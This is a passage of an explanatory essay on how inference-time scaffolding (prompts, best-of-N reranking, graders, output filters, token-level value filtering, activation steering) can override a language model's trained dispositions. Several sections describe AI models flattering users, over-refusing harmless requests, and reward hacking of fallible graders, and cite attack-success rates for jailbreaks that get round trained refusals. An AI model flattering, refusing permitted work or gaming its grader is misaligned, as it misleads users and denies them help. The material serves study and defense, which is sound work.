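# How far inference-time safety scaffolding can override a model's trained dispositions

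## What is being overridden, and with what tools

Inference-time safety scaffolding is the set of measures that developers add around a trained large language model to make its output safer without changing its weights. The model is a neural network that generates text, and its weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that its behaviour depends on. Inference is the stage after training, when people use the model. A scaffold consists of code, prompts and sometimes other models. It acts on the model's input, on its choice of words as it writes, or on its output. Familiar examples are the hidden instructions that precede a chatbot conversation and the classifier that blocks a dangerous answer before the user sees it.

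Developers have practical reasons to use a scaffold instead of retraining. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining is expensive and can overwrite things the model had learned. Outsiders also cannot retrain a commercial model whose weights the company keeps private. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers must repeat the training whenever the objective or the model changes. A scaffold avoids most of these problems. Whether it can do the same job is less clear, and depends on what training leaves in the model and what each kind of scaffold adds.

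### From probabilities to text

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step the network processes all the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The program that runs the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the step until it draws a marker that ends the response. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

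Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a seriously flawed business plan, and the response so far reads "Your plan is". The model might give "excellent" a probability of 60%, "promising" 30% and "unworkable" 10%. The operator can change these probabilities through sampling settings, which *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) treats as adapters on the next-token distribution. Temperature is a constant that divides every logit. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and close to zero the program always picks the most likely token. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, so with k set to 2, "unworkable" drops to zero and the other two words share its probability. Top-p sampling, which *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents as a remedy for the rigidity of a fixed k, keeps the smallest set of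 tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. Nobody designed these settings for safety, but each can change how often the model tells the user that the plan is unworkable.

Training shapes the distribution in two stages. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that during pretraining the model learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and web forums. This gives it a distribution over plausible continuations, both good and bad. After a request for an opinion on a business plan, it might continue with praise, ridicule, or a question from another forum user. Fine-tuning then moves probability among these continuations. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) describes the usual two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on pairs of instructions and answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate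 reward model scores the model's responses by how much people would like them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Researchers disagree about how much fine-tuning adds and how much it only brings out what the model learned in pretraining. The "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that it mostly does the latter.

On this account, a refusal is a sequence of tokens that training has made very probable after certain requests, with no separate rule or switch behind it. The same is true of other dispositions. A disposition is what a model tends to do in a kind of situation, measured as the probability of each kind of response. Researchers estimate these probabilities by collecting prompts that present the situation, sampling many responses and counting how many there are of each kind. A model that praises flawed plans in 60 of 100 samples has a disposition to flatter, although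 the other 40 show that it can do something else. A scaffold overrides a disposition if the model and scaffold together produce a different pattern of responses from the model alone.

There is a formal reason to think that a scaffold might do the work of fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in its standard form, maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Welleck and colleagues give the ideal solution to that problem:

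new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

β sets the strength of the penalty. Reinforcement learning approaches this distribution by changing the model's weights. A program can also approximate it at inference by reweighting tokens or choosing among several responses. Because the formula multiplies the old probability, a response that starts out very improbable needs a very large reward to become likely, and one that starts at zero stays at zero.

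### Two meanings of "base model"

Researchers use "base model" in two senses, and a reader who confuses them will misread the findings. For Marks and colleagues, as for *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, a base model has had only pretraining. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses "base policy" for the model inside the scaffold, whatever its training, including fine-tuning. Einbinder and colleagues likewise count Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct among their "base LLMs", though both were already tuned to follow instructions.

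A scaffold that "improves the base model" may be strengthening a tendency to refuse that came from fine-tuning, or it may be working on a model that never had that tendency. This section uses separate terms to avoid the ambiguity. The underlying model is the model inside the scaffold, whatever training it has had. A pretrained-only model has learned to predict text but has not been fine-tuned to follow instructions or refuse requests. An aligned model has been fine-tuned to follow instructions and avoid harmful output.

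### Where a scaffold can act

Pan and colleagues sort scaffolds by whether they act before, during or after decoding, the process of turning probabilities into text. It is easiest to intervene before the model writes anything. An operator can tell the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness, wrap the user's request in a reminder to respond responsibly, or show it a few sample conversations. Marks and colleagues describe the effect as conditioning in the sense of probability theory, because a different opening text makes different continuations the most probable. The prompt can include new facts, as when a program retrieves relevant rules and pastes them in, but the response still has to come from the model's own distribution. An instruction to be frank about business plans will therefore do little for a model in which frank assessments remain improbable under any instruction. This kind of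 scaffold needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works on closed commercial models.

A token filter acts while the model is writing. In the version that Einbinder and colleagues propose, a small classifier reads the model's internal state and estimates the probability that the finished response would be safe if the model continued as usual. The program draws a batch of candidate tokens and accepts the first one whose estimate reaches a threshold. If none does, it takes the one with the highest estimate. In the idealised version, tokens below the threshold get zero probability and the rest keep their relative probabilities. Other methods reweight tokens by their estimated safety without excluding any. In both approaches, the safety estimates come from a classifier trained on labelled examples, but the tokens still come from the underlying model, so the filter can only choose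 the least bad one when every likely token leads to a bad response.

Guide models contribute preferences over the words themselves. A common arrangement uses two small models, one aligned and the other its unaligned counterpart. At each step the program compares the probabilities that the two give to each token and shifts the underlying model in the same direction:

new probability ∝ underlying model × (aligned guide / unaligned guide)^α

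The exponent α sets the strength. If α is 1 and the aligned guide gives "unworkable" twice the probability that its counterpart does, the underlying model's probability for that word doubles before rescaling. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes one such scheme, emulated fine-tuning, in which the pair steers a third, unaligned model. Because the correction comes from outside the underlying model, it can in principle add a disposition that the model never had. The method needs the underlying model's token probabilities, which commercial interfaces increasingly withhold, according to Welleck and colleagues. It often also needs a guide from the same series of models.

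Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. Researchers run the model on contrasting inputs, such as harmful and harmless requests, and take the average difference between the two sets of activations. They then add that difference, called a steering vector, to the activations during generation. According to Wang and colleagues, the core idea is that the model already encodes the information it needs. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) points out that vectors taken from the model's own activations therefore depend on the model still encoding safety reliably. If training has damaged that encoding, the model has no reliable safety signal to amplify. The alternative is to take the correction from an aligned guide model. Direct transfer requires the two models' activations to have the same size and layout, so in practice the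 models must come from the same family unless researchers first build a translation between them.

After the model completes a response, a filter can classify it and block it if the predicted risk is too high. The filter usually relies on a separate classifier, and the only text it adds is a stock refusal. Best-of-N also works with complete responses. It draws N of them from the underlying model, has a grader score each one, and returns the one with the highest score. The grader can be a separately trained reward model, or developers can derive it from the underlying model, as Huang and colleagues note, in which case the choice reflects the model's own judgement. Developers can also pass the response to a second model trained to rewrite it, which both judges the response and supplies new text.

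In a self-critique loop, the model answers, judges its answer against stated rules, and rewrites it, and the cycle can repeat. In the simplest form, one model does all three steps with three different prompts. The rules come from outside, but the judgement and the new wording are the model's own. Welleck and colleagues call this intrinsic refinement, as opposed to extrinsic refinement, where new information arrives between drafts, such as a compiler error or a test result. Such feedback is easy to get for code, but a compiler can't detect that an answer flatters its reader.

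The boundaries between these types are not strict. For example, Pan and colleagues class RAIN as a technique that acts during decoding, but it relies on the model to evaluate its own partial text and rewind when the evaluation is poor.

### Suppressing a bad output, supplying a good one

If someone asks for instructions for making a nerve agent, almost any refusal will do, so the scaffold can print the same stored sentence every time without using the model. It hardly matters in this case that blocking a response "does not determine what should be generated instead", as Einbinder and colleagues remark.

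If a filter detects and blocks the model's praise for the flawed business plan, the user gets no answer and doesn't learn about the flaw. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave, lists flattery among the things people often see as corrosive. It also says that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe". The user needs an honest assessment of this particular plan, and since no programmer can store that in advance, something else has to supply it.

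Suppressing bad responses sometimes yields good ones, because the probability shifts to the responses that remain. Suppose 60% of a model's responses praise a plan, 30% are evasive and 10% honestly name its flaw. A filter that removes the praise leaves responses that are 75% evasive and 25% honest. If a second model also praises the plan 60% of the time, but is evasive in 5% of responses and honest in 35%, the same filter makes it honest 87.5% of the time. Before filtering, the two models would look equally bad on a test that counted only flattery. This is one reason the same scaffold can help one model and do little for another.

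### What "ceiling" can mean

Researchers who say that training limits how much scaffolding can achieve may be referring to any of three obstacles, which have different remedies.

The model may be unable, in practice, to produce the response. Softmax gives every string of text a nonzero probability, but a model that lacks the necessary knowledge could produce the response only by luck. If the business plan fails because of a licensing rule that took effect after the model's training ended, resampling and self-criticism won't supply the rule. The information has to come from outside the model, through a retrieved document or another model that has it. An operator can also cause this problem by accident. The top-k setting of 2 in the earlier example rules out "unworkable" at that point, however many responses the program draws.

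In other cases the model can produce the desired response, but too rarely to find it in a limited number of draws. If one response in 1,000 names the flaw, a batch of 16 will contain such a response about 1.6% of the time, and it takes roughly 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of finding one. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) calls this dependence on the model's ability to generate good candidates a fundamental limitation of sampling-based methods. The theoretical literature discusses it in terms of coverage, which is how much probability the underlying model already gives to the desired responses. More computing power helps here, as does an instruction or a guide model that makes the good response more likely on each draw.

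Selection can also fail when a good response is among the candidates but the grader does not identify it. The scaffold has only the grader's score to go on, not the response's true quality, so Huang and colleagues treat the grader's accuracy as a limit that no selection method can fully remove. For example, a grader trained on ratings from people who enjoyed praise would score flattering responses highest. Best-of-N would then return the most flattering of the N candidates, making the system more flattering than the underlying model on its own. This is an instance of reward hacking, which means choosing answers that score well with the grader but are actually worse. Drawing more candidates helps when good responses are rare, but here it would only give the grader more flattery to choose from. In a self-critique loop, the underlying model is itself the grader, so the disposition that needs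 correcting may also affect its judgment of whether anything is wrong.

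## Choosing among a model's own answers: theory and tests of reranking

Best-of-N is the simplest way to get a better answer from a model without changing its weights. It independently samples N responses to the same prompt and returns the one a grader scores highest. With N set to 1, the user gets the model's ordinary answer. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the probability of success as the chance that a good candidate exists multiplied by the chance that the grader selects it if it does. Extra computing power reliably improves only the chance that a good candidate exists.

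### How often a good answer turns up

Let p be the probability that a single response to a particular prompt is good, by whatever standard the operator has in mind. One draw fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent draws all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. So

probability of at least one good response = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each response has a 1% chance of being good, a batch of 100 contains a good one 63% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, a batch of 1,000 contains a good one about 0.1% of the time, and reaching 63% would take a million draws. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, assume that the model has at least a probability γ of giving a good response on practically every prompt. Under that assumption, (1/γ) × log(1/ε) draws are enough to bring the chance of getting no good response below ε. For a 5% chance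 of getting none, that is about 300 draws when γ is 1% and about 3 million when γ is one in a million.

p is almost never exactly zero, because softmax leaves every possible text some chance of appearing unless a setting such as top-k has removed a token or the computer has rounded a tiny value down to zero. The chance can be absurdly small, though. A 200-token response in which every token has a probability of one half comes up about once in 10^60 draws. Best-of-N is usable at all because p adds up the probabilities of every acceptable wording, and there are a great many of them. Nobody can compute that sum directly, so researchers estimate p by sampling. A thousand samples without a good response can't tell them whether p is one in 10,000 or one in a trillion. In practice the ceiling on resampling is therefore rarity, and it's often hard to know how far away a good response is.

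An average p can also mislead. Iyengar looked at Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 128 competition mathematics problems, where its average success rate was 27% per attempt. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct solution 96% of the time. They actually do so 61% of the time, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Refusals may well follow the same pattern. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests could be refusing every request nine times in ten, which resampling would easily fix, or it could be always refusing nine kinds of request and never the tenth, in which case resampling would not help.

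### How far best-of-N can move a model

The usual measure of how far a scaffold has moved a model is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take the logarithm of the new probability of a response divided by its old probability, and average this over the responses that the new system gives. It is zero when nothing has changed. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that for best-of-N the divergence is at most

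log N − (N − 1)/N

where log is the natural logarithm. That comes to 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000, so a tenfold increase in sampling adds only about 2.3. Several earlier papers had used this expression as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues refuted that with a toy model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a grader that prefers 1. Best-of-N then outputs 1 almost always, but the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the expression keeps growing with N. It is close to exact when the model rarely writes the same response twice, as with long free-form answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound by another route and adds bounds for other measures of distance.

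The same mathematics also limits how much best-of-N can raise a response's probability. Suppose no two responses have the same score. Best-of-N returns a response y when all N draws score no higher than y but not all score lower. If F is the share of the model's responses that score no higher than y, and F⁻ is the share that score lower, the new probability of y is F^N − (F⁻)^N. Because F − F⁻ is the old probability of y and neither share exceeds 1, the new probability is at most N times the old one. Even with a perfect grader, a thousand draws can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million response to at most one in a thousand.

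Fine-tuning does not have this cap. In the formula for ideal reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward of 14β multiplies a response's weight by about 1.2 million before rescaling. Best-of-N would need over a million new draws for every prompt to get a similar boost. The cap also has an advantage, because, as Beirami and colleagues note, a small divergence from the underlying model implies that the system keeps most of that model's abilities.

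### What a fallible grader does to the result

So far the grader has been perfect. Suppose instead that it passes every good response and also passes a share f of the bad ones, and that the program returns one of the accepted responses at random. Out of all the responses, a share p is good and passes, and a share f(1 − p) is bad and passes. The good share of what the grader accepts is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

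If a grader passes 1% of bad responses, 92% of accepted responses are good for a model with p = 10%, but only 9% are for a model with p = 0.1%. The same arithmetic applies to screening for a rare disease. Among 10,000 responses from the second model, the grader passes 10 good ones and about 100 bad ones. Iyengar's exact formula for finite N multiplies the share of accepted responses that are good by the probability that at least one response passes. By this formula, the second model returns a good response 6% of the time with 100 draws and 9% with 1,000, and further draws don't help. For 92% of that model's accepted responses to be good, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

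| Probability that one response is good | At least one good response in 100 draws | At least one in 1,000 draws | Good share of accepted responses (f = 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 92% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 9% |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

These figures largely explain why the same scaffold can have such different results with two models. They also show how much depends on whether a refusal is acceptable. Suppose the bad responses of the model with p = 0.1% are harmful. If the program draws one response and prints a stock refusal whenever the grader rejects it, a harmful response reaches the user about 1% of the time. If the program keeps drawing until a response passes, the figure is 91%. Resampling gives the grader more chances to accept a bad response, and when good responses are rare, most of the responses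 that pass are bad.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on short programming tasks. They had models of different strength generate many solutions (at least 200 per task on one of the two benchmarks) and graded them with each benchmark's ordinary unit tests. They then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to see which of the accepted programs really worked. Solutions that passed the ordinary tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. Many of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, however many times they were resampled. When delivering a faulty program was penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for weak models it could be zero. The tasks that need many attempts are the hard ones, where a passing solution is more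 likely to have passed by luck. These results are about code, but safety graders have no equivalent of a comprehensive hidden test, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

The value of f depends on the model that wrote the answers as well as on the grader, though the calculation above treats it as a property of the grader alone. On three programming benchmarks, Iyengar found that wrong solutions were more likely to pass when a more capable model wrote them. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes look more plausible. A grader tested on one model's output may therefore miss a larger share of wrong answers when the operator switches to a better model.

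Adding graders helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Three independent graders that each pass 10% of bad responses would together let through only 0.1%. In practice the errors overlap. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of 500 mathematics problems got past at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements lowered the achievable accuracy on those problems, though not on a set of graduate-level science questions. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) calculates that when an answer must pass a series of graders with shared blind spots, the remaining error falls only as a power of the number of graders, rather than exponentially as it would with independent graders. The paper checks its method only on synthetic data, but the pattern fits Iyengar's measurements. Voting among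 the candidate answers has the same weakness. On the competition problems, the most common answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right about 43% of the time regardless of the number of samples, although 98% of the problems had at least one correct solution among the samples.

### A limit on every method that samples and scores

A cleverer rule than "take the highest score" might avoid these problems. Huang and colleagues studied how well any such rule could do. In their sample-and-evaluate framework, a program is given one fixed prompt and can only draw responses from the underlying model, look up how probable each one was, and get its score from the grader. They measure the program's computation by the number of responses it draws.

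Two quantities determine the outcome. The first is the grader's error, ε², which is the average squared difference between its score and a response's true quality, taken over responses that the model typically writes. The second is the coverage coefficient, C, which compares the underlying model with a hypothetical better model that we want to match. C is the average, over the better model's responses, of each response's probability under the better model divided by its probability under the underlying one. Suppose the underlying model gives a good response with probability p, and the better model is the same model with all the bad responses removed. Each remaining response becomes 1/p times as likely, so C is 1/p. For a model that gives good responses 1% of the time, C is 100.

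Huang and colleagues prove that for any algorithm in this framework there are cases where the quality of its output falls short of the better model's by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

A grader with a typical error of 0.02 on a quality scale from 0 to 1 has an ε² of 0.0004. The shortfall is then at least 0.05 when C is 100, and at least 0.5 when C is 10,000. Drawing more responses does not reduce it, because ε² is an average over what the model usually writes. If good responses are 1% of the total, a grader can be off by 0.2 on every one of them and perfect everywhere else, and its average squared error will still be only 0.0004. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a grader handles responses the model seldom gives, which are the ones a safety scaffold most needs it to recognise.

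The bound is a worst case. Bad combinations of model, grader and task exist, but a particular grader's mistakes may happen to do no damage. The bound also applies only to programs that sample and score answers to a fixed prompt. An instruction placed before the user's message changes the distribution of samples, and therefore the coverage. A guide model adds another model's probabilities, which the framework does not include. Value-filtered decoding accepts or rejects individual tokens, which also requires access outside the framework, although the tokens still come from the underlying model. The theorem therefore shows that reranking depends on what training has already made reasonably likely, but not that training sets a ceiling on scaffolding in general.

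Other theoretical work also depends on what the model can already produce. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) finds that coverage and the grader's error rates jointly determine how far a sampling method falls short. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which compares selection rules that trust high scores with rules that distrust them, assumes a model that can already produce high-quality responses by chance. Hanneke and colleagues are unusual in not assuming a ready-made grader. They ask when a program can learn, from examples labelled good or bad, to pick good responses. The answer depends on how flexible the set of candidate standards for a good response is. Suppose there is a list of pairs of responses such that, for every possible way of naming one good and one bad response in each pair, some candidate standard agrees. If such lists can be arbitrarily long, labels on past examples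 are not a reliable guide to new ones, and learning fails. If their length has a limit, learning succeeds, by training a program to compare two responses and then running a tournament among the model's responses. Labelled data can therefore supply the grader, but the theorem still assumes that the model already produces good responses with at least the minimum probability γ.

### When more candidates make things worse

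For best-of-N in particular, Huang and colleagues show that the shortfall is at most roughly

C/N + √(N × ε²)

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain something good. The second grows, because the highest of many scores is increasingly likely to be one that the grader got wrong. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually the one who most overestimated what the item was worth. Past some value of N, which Khalaf and colleagues call the hacking threshold, the score of the chosen response keeps rising while its true quality falls.

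They also prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as N increases, so it may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. This makes it practical to search for the best N, but the search needs some measurements of true quality because the grader's score rises in all four cases. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the score and true quality diverging on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With three different models and a small open reward model as the grader, the score climbed steadily with N while accuracy peaked and then declined. Its method needs one response of known quality per prompt from past use. It estimates the improvement at each N, subtracts a margin for uncertainty, and returns to a single draw if no N is reliably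 better. With enough data, the result has a high probability of being no worse than the model alone.

Huang and colleagues instead propose a different selection rule, InferenceTimePessimism. It draws N responses and uses their scores to set a cutoff, λ. Responses that score below λ get no weight, and the others get a weight of (score − λ)/β, where β controls how cautious the selection is. The algorithm then goes through the responses in turn, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. Best-of-N always takes the top-scoring response, so increasing N makes it more likely to select one of the rare, high-scoring responses where the grader is least reliable. In InferenceTimePessimism, β limits how much more likely any response can become, and increasing N does not loosen that limit. The algorithm's guarantee matches the lower bound up to a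 constant and does not get worse as N grows.

The researchers tested both methods on GSM8K and two other sets of questions with checkable answers. On GSM8K they used Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and 8,192 candidates per question. With the weakest of four graders, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with the model alone, while the pessimistic algorithm left it about the same. With the largest grader, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic algorithm by 12.4%. The pessimistic algorithm therefore mainly protects against a bad grader, though many of the differences across the three test sets were not statistically significant. These tests don't measure safety. They use mathematics questions, where an answer is right or wrong and the model already gets many right, and the theory predicts that ordinary best-of-N will do well under those conditions.

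Sriraman and Block (2026), the latter also a coauthor of Huang's, dispute how much of the problem is real in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They point out that reward models learn from comparisons between pairs of responses, so there may be no true numerical quality for the models to get wrong. They therefore judge a method by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which its response beats one from the underlying model. By that measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, and the earlier pessimistic algorithm can be arbitrarily worse than their new variant. They still find that best-of-N deteriorates when N is too large, which their variant is designed to prevent.

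The two papers disagree largely about what to measure. Win rate seems better for everyday helpfulness, where people can say which of two answers they prefer but not by how much. It suits safety less well, because a slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one each count as one loss. An operator who cares about rare, severe failures needs something closer to the average quality that Huang and colleagues used, with harms weighted by severity. The papers agree that extra sampling becomes a risk when the grader is imperfect, which is the most important point for scaffolding.

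### Tests on safety

Most of the experiments above concern mathematics or code, but Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Saffron-1*, tested how well extra sampling protects a model against attacks that get around its trained refusals. They sampled from an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and graded the output with Llama Guard 3 1B, a small model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe text. Besides best-of-N, they tried two search methods that had worked well on reasoning problems. Beam search keeps several unfinished responses, extends each in several ways, and retains the highest-scoring extensions. Monte Carlo tree search explores possible continuations before choosing one.

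Beam search and tree search both did worse than best-of-N for the same amount of computation. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 90% of the time against the unprotected model, 79% against tree search, 76% against beam search and 58% against best-of-N. The order was the same on a second set of 200 dangerous or offensive prompts. Qiu and colleagues give two reasons. First, search methods call the grader at every step, while best-of-N calls it once per finished response. Doubling the number of extensions that beam search explored, from two to four, reduced attack success from 78% to 56% but increased computation by a factor of 2.6. Second, safety questions are open-ended, so a program can't check candidates by looking for the answer that most of them agree on.

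The paper's own method, SAFFRON-1, is a beam search with a modified grader that scores all the possible next tokens in a single call. It reduced attack success to 41% for the same computation. Widening the search from 1 to 16 to 64 candidates lowered attack success from 83% to 50% to 34%. The model had not been specially trained to resist this attack, so the scaffold was clearly overriding what it would otherwise have done, though each further gain took several times as many candidates. The outputs were also more varied than those of a model trained to resist the attack, which began 77% of its responses with the same sentence of refusal. In a few examples in the paper, SAFFRON-1 declined a request about self-harm and then suggested a crisis line. Those examples were selected, and the tests covered only the first 32 tokens of each response.

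*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* reports a similar test with a newer underlying model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a much larger grader. With the model again under attack, best-of-64 reduced the share of successful attacks on HEx-PHI from 54.0% to 34.3%. It also cut refusals of harmless requests from 6.0% to 0.4%, so the safety gain did not come from indiscriminate refusal.

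The 34.3% is higher than we would expect if each draw had a 46% chance of being safe on every prompt, since a batch of 64 would then almost always contain a safe response. Either some prompts almost never led to a safe response, or the grader scored a harmful one above the safe ones available. The headline figures do not distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies. The paper emphasises the first, and proposes inserting a few tokens, chosen using the grader's gradients, at points where the model is uncertain. This changes what the model writes next, so the method does more than rerank.

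### Graders that share the model's fault

The theory so far assumes nothing about the kind of errors the grader makes. In practice, these errors are often biased in one direction, which can be the same as the direction of the model's own errors. This is likely when both learned from similar human ratings. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong, is the best-studied example.

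*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested whether the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 favoured sycophantic answers. The researchers collected common misconceptions and compared truthful corrections with persuasive answers that agreed with them. Both the preference model and human judges chose the sycophantic answer a non-negligible fraction of the time. The researchers also used the preference model to pick the best of N responses from a sycophantic model, and counted how often the selected response was truthful. Claude 2 is long out of date, but the experiment showed that a preference model, the standard grader for reranking, could favour the sycophantic answers it was supposed to filter out.

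Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the exact condition for this to happen. For each response, let U be the share of the model's responses that score no higher. Then best-of-N changes the rate of sycophancy by

N × Cov(sycophancy, U^(N − 1))

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together. As N grows, U^(N − 1) becomes negligible for all but the highest-scoring responses, so what counts is how common sycophancy is among those. Suppose a model flatters users in half of its responses, but in 80% of the tenth that the grader scores highest. With 50 draws, the winner comes from that top tenth more than 99% of the time, and the rate of flattery rises from 50% to about 80%. The grader might still prefer honest responses on average. A few extremely flattering responses with very high scores are enough to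 reverse the effect at large N.

For a behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't, the covariance includes the factor q(1 − q), where q is the model's initial rate of that behaviour. If the model almost never flatters, best-of-N can't increase flattery much unless N is very large. The same factor limits how much a good grader can reduce flattery in a model that almost always flatters. Reranking has the greatest effect, in either direction, on models that show the behaviour at an intermediate rate after training.

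Shapira and colleagues trace the fault to raters who favour answers that agree with them. In their experiments with several models and datasets, the reward model's scores often favoured agreement, and this bias predicted which way the model's behaviour moved. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) qualifies this account. In three widely used human preference datasets, the preferred responses were only slightly more validating on average, and many pairs were tied. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The pressure towards agreement therefore varies with the subject, how open the user is to correction, and how the ratings were collected.

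That makes the fault harder to catch, because a reward model could pass an overall test for sycophancy and still reward it on the subjects where its raters did. A larger N would then make the system worse on those subjects and better elsewhere. A second grader trained on the same ratings would probably miss the same cases. A grader that checks claims against outside evidence has a better chance of catching them, but it can only choose an honest response if the underlying model writes one.

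## Blocking and pruning: what filters can and cannot guarantee

Best-of-N always gives the user one of the model's own responses. A filter can also withhold them, so it could block all harmful output by answering every request with a stock refusal, but nobody would use such a filter. Every limit on filters is therefore a limit on how much harm they can remove at a given level of usefulness. The 2024 paper *PrimeGuard* calls this trade-off between safety and helpfulness the "guardrail tax".

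### What safety costs in refusals

Lowering the risk score at which a filter blocks a request or response catches more harm, but it also causes more over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) measured both effects in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*. They used Jev, a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question, to screen 720 harmful and 250 harmless prompts sent to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, a benchmark of questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to choke an opponent in judo. Without Jev, Qwen answered 73.2% of the harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of the harmless ones. When Jev blocked every prompt with a risk score of 0.5 or more, Qwen answered only 2.4% of the harmful prompts, but refusals of harmless prompts rose to 10.8%.

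XSTest is deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would probably run into fewer mistaken refusals. But ordinary users send few harmful requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the others, it turns away about ten harmless requests for every harmful one it stops.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tried a two-stage filter that blocked prompts outright only at a score of 0.9 or more. For scores between 0.3 and 0.9, it let the model answer and then had Jev check the response. This reduced refusals of harmless prompts to 4.0%, but 5.6% of the harmful prompts now got an answer. The second check was not very accurate. Of the 13 responses it blocked, a coauthor judged seven harmful and six safe. When the researchers tuned both designs to refuse the same share of harmless prompts, the two-stage filter did slightly better, but not consistently on prompts kept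 out of the tuning. Most of the difference between the two designs came from how each balanced blocking harmful prompts against answering harmless ones.

A better filter can reduce both kinds of error at once. XSTest also contains 200 harmful prompts. At the 0.5 threshold, Jev wrongly blocked 9.6% of the harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of the harmful ones. The filter in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) wrongly flagged 4.0% of the harmless prompts, and its overall score implies that it missed about 4.5% of the harmful ones. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filters and found that some, including the ShieldGemma series, produced far more false alarms than misses. PolyGuard-8B, one of the more balanced filters, missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe ones.

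A filter's apparent success also depends on the model behind it. Jev blocked 698 harmful prompts, but the model would have refused 188 of those anyway. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent disguised harmful requests to two open models behind WildGuard, an open filter, and counted the filter's blocks separately from the models' own refusals. Out of every 100 requests, the filter blocked 28 to 30 and the models refused another 34 to 44. The filter was responsible for only 41% to 45% of the refusals, although a safety score for the whole system would normally attribute all of them to it. In front of a model that had never learned to refuse, the same filter would lose more than half of that apparent protection.

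### Filtering one token at a time

Einbinder and colleagues propose value-filtered decoding, which filters tokens before the response is finished. It relies on the value of a partial response, which is the chance that the underlying model would finish it safely.

Suppose three tokens could come next. The first has a probability of 60% and a value of 0.05, so the model would almost always go on to write something unsafe. The second has a probability of 30% and a value of 0.6, and the third a probability of 10% and a value of 0.95. The value of the text so far is the average of the three values, weighted by probability, which is 0.305. With a threshold c of 0.1, the filter removes the first token and rescales the probabilities of the other two to 75% and 25%, so that they add up to one. The chance of a safe response rises from about 31% to 69%, even if the filter does nothing after this step.

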